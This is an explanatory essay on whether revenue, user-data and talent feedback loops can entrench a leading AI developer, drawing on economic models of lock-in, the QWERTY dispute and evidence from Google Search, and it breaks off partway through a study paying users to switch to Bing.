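# Can revenue, user data and talent entrench a frontier AI leader?

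## How revenue, data and talent could make a small lead grow

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and their best models are usually months apart. Whether a small lead grows depends partly on the resources it brings. A better model brings in more revenue, which the company can spend on computing power, or compute, mostly in the form of AI chips in data centres. It also attracts users, whose use generates data, and gives the company a reputation that draws researchers. The extra compute, data and researchers could each improve the next model and so extend the lead, a feedback loop the industry calls a "flywheel".

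Every leading developer has some version of these feedback loops, so their existence is little evidence that a small lead will grow. That depends on how much of its advantage the leader keeps through each cycle and what spreads to competitors.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the five developers with the most compute in late 2025 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which has since become part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level at the top of an index that combines many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third that month.

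### The three loops

In the revenue loop, a firm spends its revenue on compute, which it uses to test ideas and train a stronger model. Customers spend more because the new model does work they could not buy before or does existing work more reliably. The firm then has more money than its rivals to spend on data centres.

OpenAI (2026) described this cycle in March with the words "The OpenAI flywheel is simple," alongside a $122 billion funding round. Investors, not customers, supplied that money, which fits the theory a little awkwardly. In January, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's compute and revenue had both grown roughly tenfold between 2023 and 2025. The similar growth doesn't show which drove the other. A firm short of chips can sell more as soon as it has more chips, even if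 its models haven't improved.

The link from capability to revenue has better support. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors' and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed customers. Seasonal dips in use may explain some of it. If Mowshowitz is right, revenue responds within a few months to which company has the better model. A strong feedback loop needs that quick response, but it also makes a lead easy to lose.

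The data loop starts with records of how people use a model, such as when they rephrase a question, reject a line of code or give up on a task. The developer can train the next model on these records or use them to find where the current one fails. The next model then does better on the tasks people bring to it, so more people use it and produce more data. Economists call this a data network effect, in which a product improves for everyone as more people use it. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists "real-world feedback" and revenue among the things that adoption brings, and puts the company's reach at more than a billion active users. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, likewise describes usage and learning flowing back to improve the whole system.

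These descriptions come from a seller and are vague about the mechanism. Most of the feedback described is knowledge of what customers want and what frustrates them about the products. This is useful, but a rival can learn much of it by talking to the same customers. Training data from use would be harder to copy, but even there the billionth user would probably add less than the thousandth.

Talent and prestige can reinforce each other in a loop. Researchers like to work with strong colleagues, on the best models, with plenty of compute for their experiments. A firm that offers all this hires more easily, and its new researchers find improvements that add to its prestige. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* describes talent as critical now that compute is becoming more abundant. Its examples count against the loop as much as for it, however, because newer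 laboratories such as SSI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek say talent sets them apart. If much of a leader's advantage depends on a few people, a newcomer can hire them away.

The same product can also feed more than one loop. The clearest case is coding agents, which write and test software on their own. A firm with the best coding agent sells it and uses it to build the next one. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents as both an enormous moneymaker and the tool driving faster AI research.

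### Loop gain

Loop gain is how much of a relative edge remains after one trip round the loop. Each link has an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the one before it. The gain is the product of the elasticities. Above 1 the edge grows, and below 1 it fades. (Economists have formal models of such increasing returns, but the arithmetic is enough to start with.)

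Take the revenue loop with these numbers, which are invented to show the logic:

- A firm with 1% more revenue than its rival gets 0.5% more compute.
- Each extra 1% of compute adds 0.4% to capability.
- Each extra 1% of capability adds 4% to revenue.

The gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, so the 1% edge shrinks to 0.8% after one round, 0.64% after two and about 0.1% after ten. If customers are choosier, so that each extra 1% of capability adds 6% to revenue, the gain is 1.2 and the same edge grows to about 6% after ten rounds. The edge grows only if this elasticity is above 5.

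Within a single round, the better model earns more money and the money buys more compute, whether or not the lead is growing. So a company can show that every step of its flywheel works without showing that its lead will grow.

The effects of feedback loops that run at the same time add together. Suppose, in the fading case, that the firm's extra customers also supply data worth another 0.05% of capability. The total capability edge is then 0.2% + 0.05% = 0.25%. Customers' response multiplies that by 4, so the revenue edge is again exactly 1%. A data loop far too weak to sustain a lead by itself could therefore still keep the lead from fading.

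The length of a round matters as well, because longer rounds give rivals more chances to catch up. At a gain of 1.2, an edge doubles in about four rounds. That takes two years if each round lasts six months, but eight years if each round lasts two years because firms must order data centres long in advance.

Company accounts don't directly show the real elasticities. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) collects figures from the company's prospectus, in which second-quarter revenue rose almost fifteenfold in a year while spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold. In proportional terms, that gives an elasticity of about 0.5, which happens to match the invented figure. The match isn't evidence for that figure, because the calculation compares a firm with its own past rather than with a rival, and because Anthropic had to secure much of the compute before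 it could make the sales.

Some of a leader's revenue helps its rivals. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies also supply Anthropic's compute, invest in it and compete with it, so part of each marketplace sale and part of the compute bill go to firms that build rival models. Fried also reports that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke Anthropic's policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, which brings the leader a little revenue but narrows its lead, because a developer queries the stronger model on a huge scale and trains its own on the answers.

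### Leads in months and leads in multiples

A time lead is how many months a rival is behind. A ratio lead is how many times larger the leader is in compute, revenue or some measure of capability. The two can move in different directions. Suppose two firms each quadruple their effective compute every year, and one is six months behind, so it has half the leader's compute. If both speed up to sixteenfold a year and the follower stays six months behind, it has only a quarter of the leader's compute, so the ratio lead has doubled while the time lead is unchanged. If the follower instead still has half the leader's compute, its delay shrinks to three months.

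Loop gain concerns ratios, but customers often feel a lead as time, because they ask how soon a cheaper model will do the same job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The gap was about 8 points on Epoch's index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI concluded that a firm would struggle to hold a market advantage at a fixed level of capability. The firm has to keep releasing better models or win on something else, such as how well its products fit into customers' software.

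### Compute for research and compute for customers

Revenue comes from inference, which means running a finished model for users. Compute used for experiments and training earns nothing until a better model comes out. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference.

Epoch AI found that final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, took only a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments, and a firm at the frontier needs many of them because it does not yet know which ideas will work. This matters for the second link of the revenue loop because a follower that can learn which ideas succeeded may skip many of the failed experiments the leader paid for, and so get more from a smaller budget.

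Serving more customers can also leave less compute for research, at least for a while. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, and Epoch AI expects a shortage to push up the price of the most capable models. A leader whose chips are all in use has to raise prices, turn customers away or take chips from its researchers. It cannot always get more chips quickly. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from cloud companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its suppliers could put their own AI products first.

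For now, Anthropic's revenue more than covers its compute costs. Forlini puts its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $11.6 billion and its compute costs at $5.6 billion.

### How the companies count revenue

A revenue lead can look larger or smaller than it is when one firm's recognised revenue is compared with another's run-rate revenue. Recognised revenue is what a firm books under accounting rules for services it delivered in a given period. Run-rate revenue scales recent sales up to a year. To calculate its run rate, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI also multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder.

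Annualized quarterly revenue and run rate differ widely when a firm is growing fast. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion comes to about $46 billion a year, while *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites a reported run rate of $65 billion by the end of July. Both can be right, because the quarter includes April, when sales were much lower. A run rate is not a forecast, though. Third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year, so sales in August and September cannot have been far above July's.

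The other difference is in how the two companies book sales through cloud providers. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net booking. Its share of sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud is 20%, so it would book $20 of the same $100. The choice depends on which company is the principal, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic regards itself as the principal, while OpenAI considers the net figure more accurate. Accounting rules allow both methods.

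A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that booking revenue net of cloud providers' cuts would lower the company's figure by 6% to 10%. That would still have left Anthropic about $20 billion a year ahead of OpenAI at early September's run rates, so the accounting difference explains only a small part of the gap. Net revenue is also closer to the right measure for the revenue loop, because Anthropic cannot spend the cloud providers' share on chips.

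### What would count as entrenched

A leader is entrenched if its lead survives a rival's good product, a change of technique and a new round of capital. A large market share or fast-growing revenue does not make a firm entrenched, because it can lose either within a year.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that many customers could leave without much trouble if a rival offered a good product. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and have signed no multiyear commitment, while its own compute contracts run for years and carry minimum payments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, sees a threat to its margins if demand slows. In Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, several corporate buyers say their technology departments avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch.

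A change in how good models are made or sold shows whether the leader's existing advantages still matter. The rise of coding agents in late 2025 was one such change. Although OpenAI had far more users, Anthropic began earning more revenue from businesses once its coding tool became popular.

The leader's revenue can keep rivals out only if they can't raise similar sums from investors. If they can, the leader's extra revenue gives it little advantage in compute, and the first elasticity in the loop falls towards zero.

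A loop gain above 1 enlarges the lead of whichever company is ahead, so it would not guarantee that the current leader becomes entrenched. If a rival overtakes that leader with a better model, the loop starts to enlarge the rival's lead, and the old leader still owes the minimum payments on its data centres.

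## What economic theory says about leads that grow or fade

The loop gain calculation treats each elasticity as given. Economists have built models that instead derive a feedback loop's strength from the choices of buyers and firms. In these models, a lead can begin by luck, and the loop that enlarges it can weaken over time.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, wrote the best-known of these models. It first appeared in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), but economists usually cite the later version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

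Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each picks A or B and keeps it. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Both technologies improve as people adopt them, so a buyer's payoff from each is a starting value plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of that technology. Buyers know the current payoffs when they choose, but the two types arrive in random order.

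The following payoffs are invented:

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 15, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 10, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of B |
| S-type | 10, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 15, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of B |

The next buyer's choice depends on A's lead, meaning how many more adopters A has than B. An S-type starts out preferring B by 5 points, and each adopter in A's lead takes 2 points off that preference. S-types still buy B when A leads by two, but when A leads by three they prefer A by 1 point, so every later buyer picks A and the lead keeps growing. Arthur calls this point an absorbing barrier. The other barrier is where B leads by three, because R-types then buy B too.

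Suppose the first five buyers are R, R, S, R and R. A then has four adopters and B has one. If the sixth buyer is an S-type, A is worth 10 + 8 = 18 to that buyer and B is worth 15 + 2 = 17, so the S-type buys A. The market has locked in to A. If three S-types had arrived first, B would have taken the whole market, even with the same technologies and the same population of buyers.

The lead moves up or down by one with equal probability until it reaches a barrier and the market locks in, which takes nine buyers on average. Each technology starts with a one-in-two chance of winning the market. If the first buyer picks A, A's chance rises to two in three, and if A leads by two, its chance is five in six.

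The better technology can lose. If B's starting value to S-types is 19 instead of 15, the average buyer is 2 points better off with everyone using B than with everyone using A. S-types also keep choosing B for longer, until A leads by five. A still wins three times in eight.

A subsidy can reverse the outcome only if it comes early. In the original example, a subsidy of just over 1 point would bring an S-type back to B when A leads by three, but it would take more than 15 points when A leads by ten.

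Lock-in also requires that the technologies keep improving as more people adopt them. If each one stops improving after its second adopter, past adoption can never give A more than a 4-point advantage over B. This is too little to overcome an S-type's 5-point preference for B, so the two technologies share the market indefinitely. Arthur notes this exception, which matters for AI because the benefit of extra user data may level off.

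Nobody owns either technology in this model. Arthur explicitly leaves out patented methods and trade secrets, whose owners could set prices. People have since applied the same reasoning to companies, and the Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur* gives Facebook against Myspace as an example. But a company that falls behind can cut its prices or raise money, so applying the model to companies needs more argument.

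### The QWERTY dispute

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David explains that Christopher Sholes, who invented the machine, rearranged its keys to stop the typebars (the metal arms that carry the letters) from jamming. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and several rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars.

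Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its first teachers taught it on Remington's layout. David argues that QWERTY then locked in for three reasons. Typists' skills had to match their machines, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and retraining typists was expensive. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted to the typists, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of other designs began to offer QWERTY.

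David calls QWERTY the wrong standard, partly because of US Navy experiments in the 1940s. He says these showed that typists who switched to the rival Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the reported production gain in the Navy test was about 74%, but the US government ran its own trial in 1956 and kept QWERTY.

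*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Three ergonomic studies it cites found Dvorak between 2% and 6% faster. With so small a gain, most typists would be right not to retrain. David's explanation for why employers did not retrain them is that a typist could take the skill to another job. That is hard to reconcile with the ten-day figure, because an employer who recovers the cost in ten days needs the typist to stay only two weeks.

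*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports evidence that QWERTY was no accident either. On early typewriters, neighbouring typebars tended to jam when struck in succession. Typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would strike neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout. This helps explain why QWERTY was chosen, but not why it outlasted the jamming problem.

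I think Liebowitz and Margolis have the better of the argument about inferiority.

 

For a company's lead, however, it matters more whether the lock-in would have survived a much better rival. QWERTY's survival doesn't show whether it would have, because the alternative was only slightly faster.

Ownership also weakens lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the owner of a technology that will be better once many people use it can pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. Their test case is home video. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market nearly to itself for almost two years. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and VHS was outselling Beta within months, mainly because its tapes ran longer. The market did tip, because users gained from sharing a format, but it tipped to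 VHS rather than the early leader.

### When a leader gains more from investing

*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan, 1994) models two firms that set prices and sell to a stream of buyers with different tastes. Each firm's unit cost falls as its total sales rise, until it reaches a floor. A sale today therefore lowers later costs, so a firm may price below cost to win it.

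Cabral and Riordan define increasing dominance as the leader being more likely than the follower to make the next sale. In a stronger version, the leader's chance also rises with the length of its lead. They proved that both hold if firms care very little about future profits or care about them almost as much as present ones. Between those extremes, the follower can want a sale more than the leader does, because it has more left to learn. Increasing dominance need not last, because the follower still wins some buyers and its costs eventually fall to the same minimum as the leader's, which ends the leader's advantage.

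*Investment and Market Dominance* (2001), by Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler, examines more generally when a leader invests more than a follower. The leader does if an improvement is worth more to a firm that is already ahead, worth less to a firm whose rivals are strong, and no harder for the leader to make. The first condition often holds because a leader has more customers. Suppose an upgrade costs $50 and lets a firm charge each customer $1 more. A leader with 60 customers would gain $60 and buy it, while a follower with 40 would gain only $40 and would not, so the lead grows.

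The last condition is the doubtful one in AI. If the follower can copy the upgrade for $25, it makes $15 in profit and the leader makes $10, so both firms upgrade. If the leader's next idea would cost $65, the leader stops investing, while the follower can still copy what it lacks. A follower may also gain more from a new product, because a leader's new product partly replaces its existing sales, while a follower that jumps ahead wins new customers. Kenneth Arrow made this point about monopolists in 1962.

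Knowledge spillovers slow lock-in even if nobody copies a whole product. In the example based on Arthur's model, suppose half of each bonus also goes to the rival technology. An adopter of A then adds 2 points to A and 1 point to B. If S-types stay with B when the two technologies are worth the same to them, A must now lead by six buyers before they switch, and the market takes 36 buyers on average to lock in instead of nine. If the whole bonus spills over, the market never locks in.

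### Learning across users and about one user

In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish two ways that customer data improves a product. In across-user learning, data from one customer improves the product for others, as when drivers' trips improve a map. In within-user learning, a customer's repeated use improves the product for that customer, as when a music service adapts to a listener's taste.

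Across-user learning produces the data network effect and can help a firm win new customers. Within-user learning produces a switching cost, because a customer who leaves has to start again with a supplier that has no data on them. This helps a firm keep its existing customers but does little to attract new ones. If most future customers have not yet chosen a supplier, a firm could keep all its users and still lose its lead.

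Hagiu and Wright show that the outcome also depends on the shape of the learning curve, on how much data each firm already has and on which firm customers expect to do well. To see why the shape matters, suppose an incumbent has 10 million users and a newcomer has 1 million:

- If the product stops improving at 1 million users, the newcomer has already caught up.
- If every tenfold increase in users adds the same amount of quality, the incumbent is one step ahead. Each extra user teaches the newcomer about ten times as much as it teaches the incumbent, so the newcomer has good reason to offer low prices to grow.
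- If the product improves little below 5 million users and a great deal just above that, the newcomer has to pay for a long unprofitable stretch before its data helps. Here the incumbent's lead is hardest to attack.

The total amount of data a firm holds is therefore a poor measure of its advantage, which depends on how much its extra data improves the product and whether a newcomer can afford to close the data gap.

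### Economies of scale in AI models

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied this kind of reasoning to foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. They regarded the network effects of user data as relatively minor and based their main argument on cost. Training a model is expensive but running it for one more customer is cheap, so the average cost falls as use grows. The same model can also plan a holiday and check computer code, so one company can serve many industries more cheaply than many companies can serve one each. Economists call this an economy of scope.

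Scarce inputs add to the effect, because early entrants have already secured compute, data and experienced researchers, and a newcomer may have to hire people away from them at higher pay. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where older chips and less specialised engineers are enough.

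The number of firms that can stay at the frontier depends on how fast the cost of staying there grows relative to the market. Suppose customers pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and keeping up with the best models costs a firm $8 billion a year. Three equal firms would collect $10 billion each and cover that cost. With a fourth, each would collect $7.5 billion and lose money. If the market doubles and the cost stays the same, there is room for seven firms. If the cost doubles as well, there is still room for only three. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that some markets stay concentrated however large they become, because firms compete by raising their fixed spending. AI development looks like such a market. Sutton's argument implies that it will have a few large firms, but not that the current leader will be one of them.

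The assumption that running costs are low has held up less well. Inference already took up a large part of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and a leader short of chips loses customers to rivals.

Imitation is also easier than it looked in 2023, when Vipra and Korinek cited research in which small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its performance on general questions but not its breadth. By 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, which limits what a leader can charge to recover its fixed costs.

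In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close together at the top, so the market fits the small group of producers that Vipra and Korinek considered possible, rather than a monopoly. Their later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), describes fierce competition among the leading firms but still treats tipping as a risk. They also wrote in their 2023 paper that models able to improve themselves could change the analysis. Progress would then be fast and sustained, and only incumbents that made even larger investments up front would keep a durable advantage.

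### A threshold for the data flywheel

User data plays the central role in a more recent formal model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) simulates four developers whose models improve with compute and data. A developer with a 1% better model gains about 1.9% more market share. The extra use gives it more data, but its old data gradually becomes less useful as people ask for different things.

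In one model of four competing developers, flywheel intensity is how efficiently a developer turns use into good training data, divided by the rate at which that data loses value. One developer starts with 10% more data than the others. When the intensity is below about 1.5, the advantage fades and all four end up with equal market shares. Above that level, the advantage grows until one developer has the whole market.

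The comparison between learning and staleness is useful, but the threshold of 1.5 is not a measurement. Zhang and Zhang do not estimate flywheel intensity at any real company. They chose a baseline of 1.2 because it lies below the threshold, so the baseline is not evidence that the industry is below it. Their robustness test varied the main parameters by up to 20%, which raises the intensity to at most 1.44, so it did not test what happens at the threshold.

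They also derive an algebraic condition for monopoly and report that it closely matches the simulation, but it does not match with the values they print. Monopoly follows if the product of three terms exceeds 0.6: the flow of new data relative to the data going stale, the 1.9 for customers' response, and about 0.85 for the effect of data on quality. In a steady state new data exactly replaces stale data, so the first term is 1 and the product is about 1.6. The formula therefore predicts that the market will tip even in the baseline, where the simulation shows it to be stable. The first term is also 1 at every flywheel intensity, so the formula cannot produce a threshold of 1.5 or any other value, and only the simulation supports the threshold.

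In the simulations, obsolescence reduces the leading firm's share from 25% to almost nothing within three years if it stops investing. A firm in this model has to keep spending to hold its lead. Obsolescence therefore makes it easier for a follower to catch a complacent leader, but it also raises the yearly cost of staying in the race, which favours the firm with the most revenue. David Besanko and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (2010). When firms forget some of what they learned, they may compete harder on price, which can make the market more concentrated.

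Whether a follower can keep up then depends largely on where it gets its money. In Zhang and Zhang's model, each firm invests in proportion to its revenue. In one simulation, a single firm raises its research effort by half while its three rivals keep to their old plans, and it takes nearly the whole market within five years. The rivals would have had to spend about 1.7 times as much to hold their position. A firm that relies on its own shrinking revenue cannot do that, but one with rich investors or a profitable parent company can.

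However, outside capital does not protect followers permanently. Investors fund a follower's catch-up because they expect the follower to earn the money back. If they come to believe that the leader will keep pulling ahead, they may stop investing, which helps the leader pull ahead. Arthur expected the same self-fulfilling effect among competing standards, where buyers choose the one they think others will choose.

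### Conditions to check in each case

A feedback loop is more likely to entrench a leader when these conditions hold:

- **The curve is still steep.** More revenue, data or staff still improves the product noticeably at the leader's present size.
- **The gains stay private.** Rivals cannot copy the improvement, or hire the people behind it, for much less than it cost the leader.
- **The gains last.** What the leader learns or buys in one round is still useful in the next.
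- **Customers respond.** A small advantage in quality brings many new customers, or existing customers find it costly to leave.
- **The leader can serve them.** It has enough compute for the customers it wins without starving its research.
- **Followers run short of money.** Investors or parent companies will not pay for a rival to catch up.

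## Google Search: user data as an advantage

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches, and each one adds to its record of what people looked for and which result they chose. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2020, arguing that this record improved Google's results, that better results drew more searches, and that Google's contracts with phone and browser makers kept rivals from building a comparable record. Google replied that people choose it for its quality and that extra data soon adds little. Economists have measured much of what the two sides disputed, so the evidence on a data network effect is better for search than for AI products.

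### How clicks improve a ranking

A search engine collects pages from the web and stores copies in an index. When someone enters a query, the engine picks pages from the index and scores them on signals such as matching words and links from other sites. It shows the highest-scoring pages in order and logs what the user does next. A click followed by a long stay suggests that the page helped, while a quick return to the results suggests that it didn't.

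The engine has to allow for a result's position, because people tend to click whatever is at the top. Suppose a page in third place usually gets 10% of the clicks, but for one query it gets 30%. The engine can then move that page up for the next person who enters the same query.

Suppose that, after this allowance, 30% of people who see page A would click it, compared with 20% for page B. If the engine has shown each page 20 times, chance alone will give B at least as many clicks as A nearly three times in ten. If it has shown each page 1,000 times, that almost never happens. Even an engine with a modest number of users soon has enough clicks to compare pages for queries like "weather" or "facebook", but it may never have enough for a query that a few dozen people enter each year.

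Such rare queries make up a large part of the traffic. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 38.7% of searches on Microsoft's Bing were for queries that came up fewer than 100 times in a year. A query that is rare on one engine can be fairly common on another. Google has roughly eight times Bing's share of US desktop searches, so it would receive a query about 720 times in the same period that Bing receives it 90 times.

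### What the court found

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in the government's case that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2024). He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. In a comparison of 3.7 million distinct queries on Google and Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and just under 5% only on Bing.

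Google's Navboost system uses a record of which results people clicked for a query over the previous 13 months. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data. Until 2017, Navboost used 18 months of data. Google's ability to shorten the period suggests that the oldest clicks added little, at least for a search engine of Google's size.

Mehta based his ruling on Google's contracts, however. Google paid phone makers, browser developers and mobile networks $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine, nearly four times all its other search-specific costs combined. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. About half of US queries went through places the contracts covered, such as the address bar in Apple's Safari browser.

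These payments form a revenue loop that would work even if Google learned nothing from clicks. Google pays for the defaults with revenue from search advertising, and the defaults bring in more searches on which it can sell ads. A rival with fewer advertisers earns less from each search, so it can offer a phone maker less for the same position.

### How much extra data improves results

Popular queries have a higher click-through rate, meaning that people click on a result more often, but this may be because popular queries are easier to answer rather than because search engines have more data on them. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by following about 18,000 queries that were new to two large search engines. Each query started with fewer than 200 clicks and collected between 1,000 and 2,000 within the year. Over the first 1,000 clicks, the click-through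 rate rose by about 2 percentage points from around 70%. Comparing rare and popular queries directly had suggested a gap of around 20%, so most of that gap probably reflects how hard the queries are.

The improvement came from the engine learning to rank the right pages nearer the top. About 98% of clicks went to pages that it already knew.

He et al. also measured how much an engine learns about one query from others. The first time anyone searched for "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant", both engines did well because they already had data on Pasadena, restaurants and Ethiopian food. When they grouped queries that led people to the same pages, 1.1 billion rare queries reduced to about 118 million intents. Rare queries therefore handicap a small engine less than their number suggests, although a larger engine can draw on more links between queries.

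How much 2 points matters depends on the gap between competitors. In a hypothetical example from He and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, a newcomer reaches a 60% click-through rate without any user data, while the established engines are at 70%. The 2 or 3 points from data would then make up 20–30% of the difference. They also thought a major improvement in the ranking algorithm could outweigh the larger firm's data advantage.

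Allcott and colleagues repeated the exercise with Bing's own logs for 43,991 new search terms. People who look up a news story early may be keener to click than latecomers, so the researchers counted only the changes in clicks that came from a change in the top result. They found that each doubling of the data adds about the same amount to the click-through rate. Giving Bing all of Google's data, an eightfold increase, would raise its rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, or a little over 0.4 percentage points per doubling. These rates are lower than He's because they count only clicks on the top result.

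If that curve held across the whole market, a newcomer with a thousandth of Google's queries would be ten doublings behind, which would put it more than 4 points behind. The data gap would then matter much less to Bing than to a small entrant.

### An experiment at a small search engine

The best evidence on small entrants comes from Cliqz, a privacy-focused search engine based in Munich. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues persuaded Cliqz to run the same queries through the same algorithm with different amounts of user data, so any difference in the results came from the data. They also collected Google and Bing results for the same German queries in April 2020. Outside assessors rated all the results without knowing which engine had produced them.

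More data improved Cliqz's results substantially for rare queries but hardly at all for popular ones, where Cliqz was already about as good as Google. Cliqz's results were much worse for rare queries than for popular ones, while Google's were only slightly worse. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in the sample, far more than in the Bing study, partly because the two studies define rarity differently and sample different engines. Cliqz's owner, the publisher Hubert Burda Media, closed the search engine that same spring.

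Search records from Yahoo suggest that the volume of queries is only part of the advantage. *Complementarities in learning from data*, by Schäfer and Sapi, uses these records to study whether knowing more about individual users helps an engine learn from everyone. According to Allcott and colleagues, Schäfer and Sapi found that going from one search to 5,000 on the same query raised the click-through rate by 3 to 5 points. Klein and colleagues report that the learning was faster when Yahoo had more personal information about the people searching. Learning about one user and learning across users helped each other here, so a firm that knows its users well may get more out of each search than a rival with the same number of searches.

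Klein and colleagues describe a trial in China by a smaller search engine that had been using the market leader's system to produce its own search suggestions. When the smaller engine stopped using the leader's system for some users, clicks on its suggestions fell by 4.6%. Its algorithm could adjust to the change, so the figure isn't a pure measure of the data's value. The trial still shows that a follower can benefit from the leader's data without owning it.

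### Shorter records, no visible harm

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, tested whether search results get worse when an engine gives up old data. Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the time it kept search records from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing went from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. If results had got worse, more British users should have gone straight from one search to another search page to try again. Chiou and Tucker found no significant increase for either company, and no significant change when Yahoo went back up to 18 months in 2011.

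This is weaker evidence against the data loop than it seems, because both cuts mainly removed information that could identify a person, such as internet addresses. A company can remove that information and still keep a count of which result people chose for each query, and these counts are what improve a ranking for everyone.

The Yahoo estimate is also imprecise. The average search site received 0.85% of the clicks leaving a search engine. Two months after Yahoo's cut, the estimated change in that share was close to zero, but its standard error was 0.12 percentage points, so repeat searches could have risen by about a quarter. The Bing estimate for the same period is more precise and rules out all but a very small increase.

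Yahoo, for its part, said that it went back to longer records because it needed them to compete, particularly for personalised services.

### Paying people to change search engine

None of these studies shows whether better results win customers, which is the other half of the loop. Allcott and colleagues tested this in the spring of 2024 on American desktop users, almost all of whom used Google. The analysis covers 1,461 people who kept a browser extension that recorded their searches. The researchers randomly assigned Google users to different treatments:

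- **Choice.** They asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it. Only 1.2% moved to Bing.
- **Two weeks of Bing.** They paid people to use Bing for 14 days and then asked them to choose. With $10 on offer, 58% switched, and 33% of those stayed with Bing once the payments had stopped.
- **A change of default.** They paid people $10 to make Bing the default for two days and then left them alone. 81% accepted, and 46% of those were still using Bing two months later.

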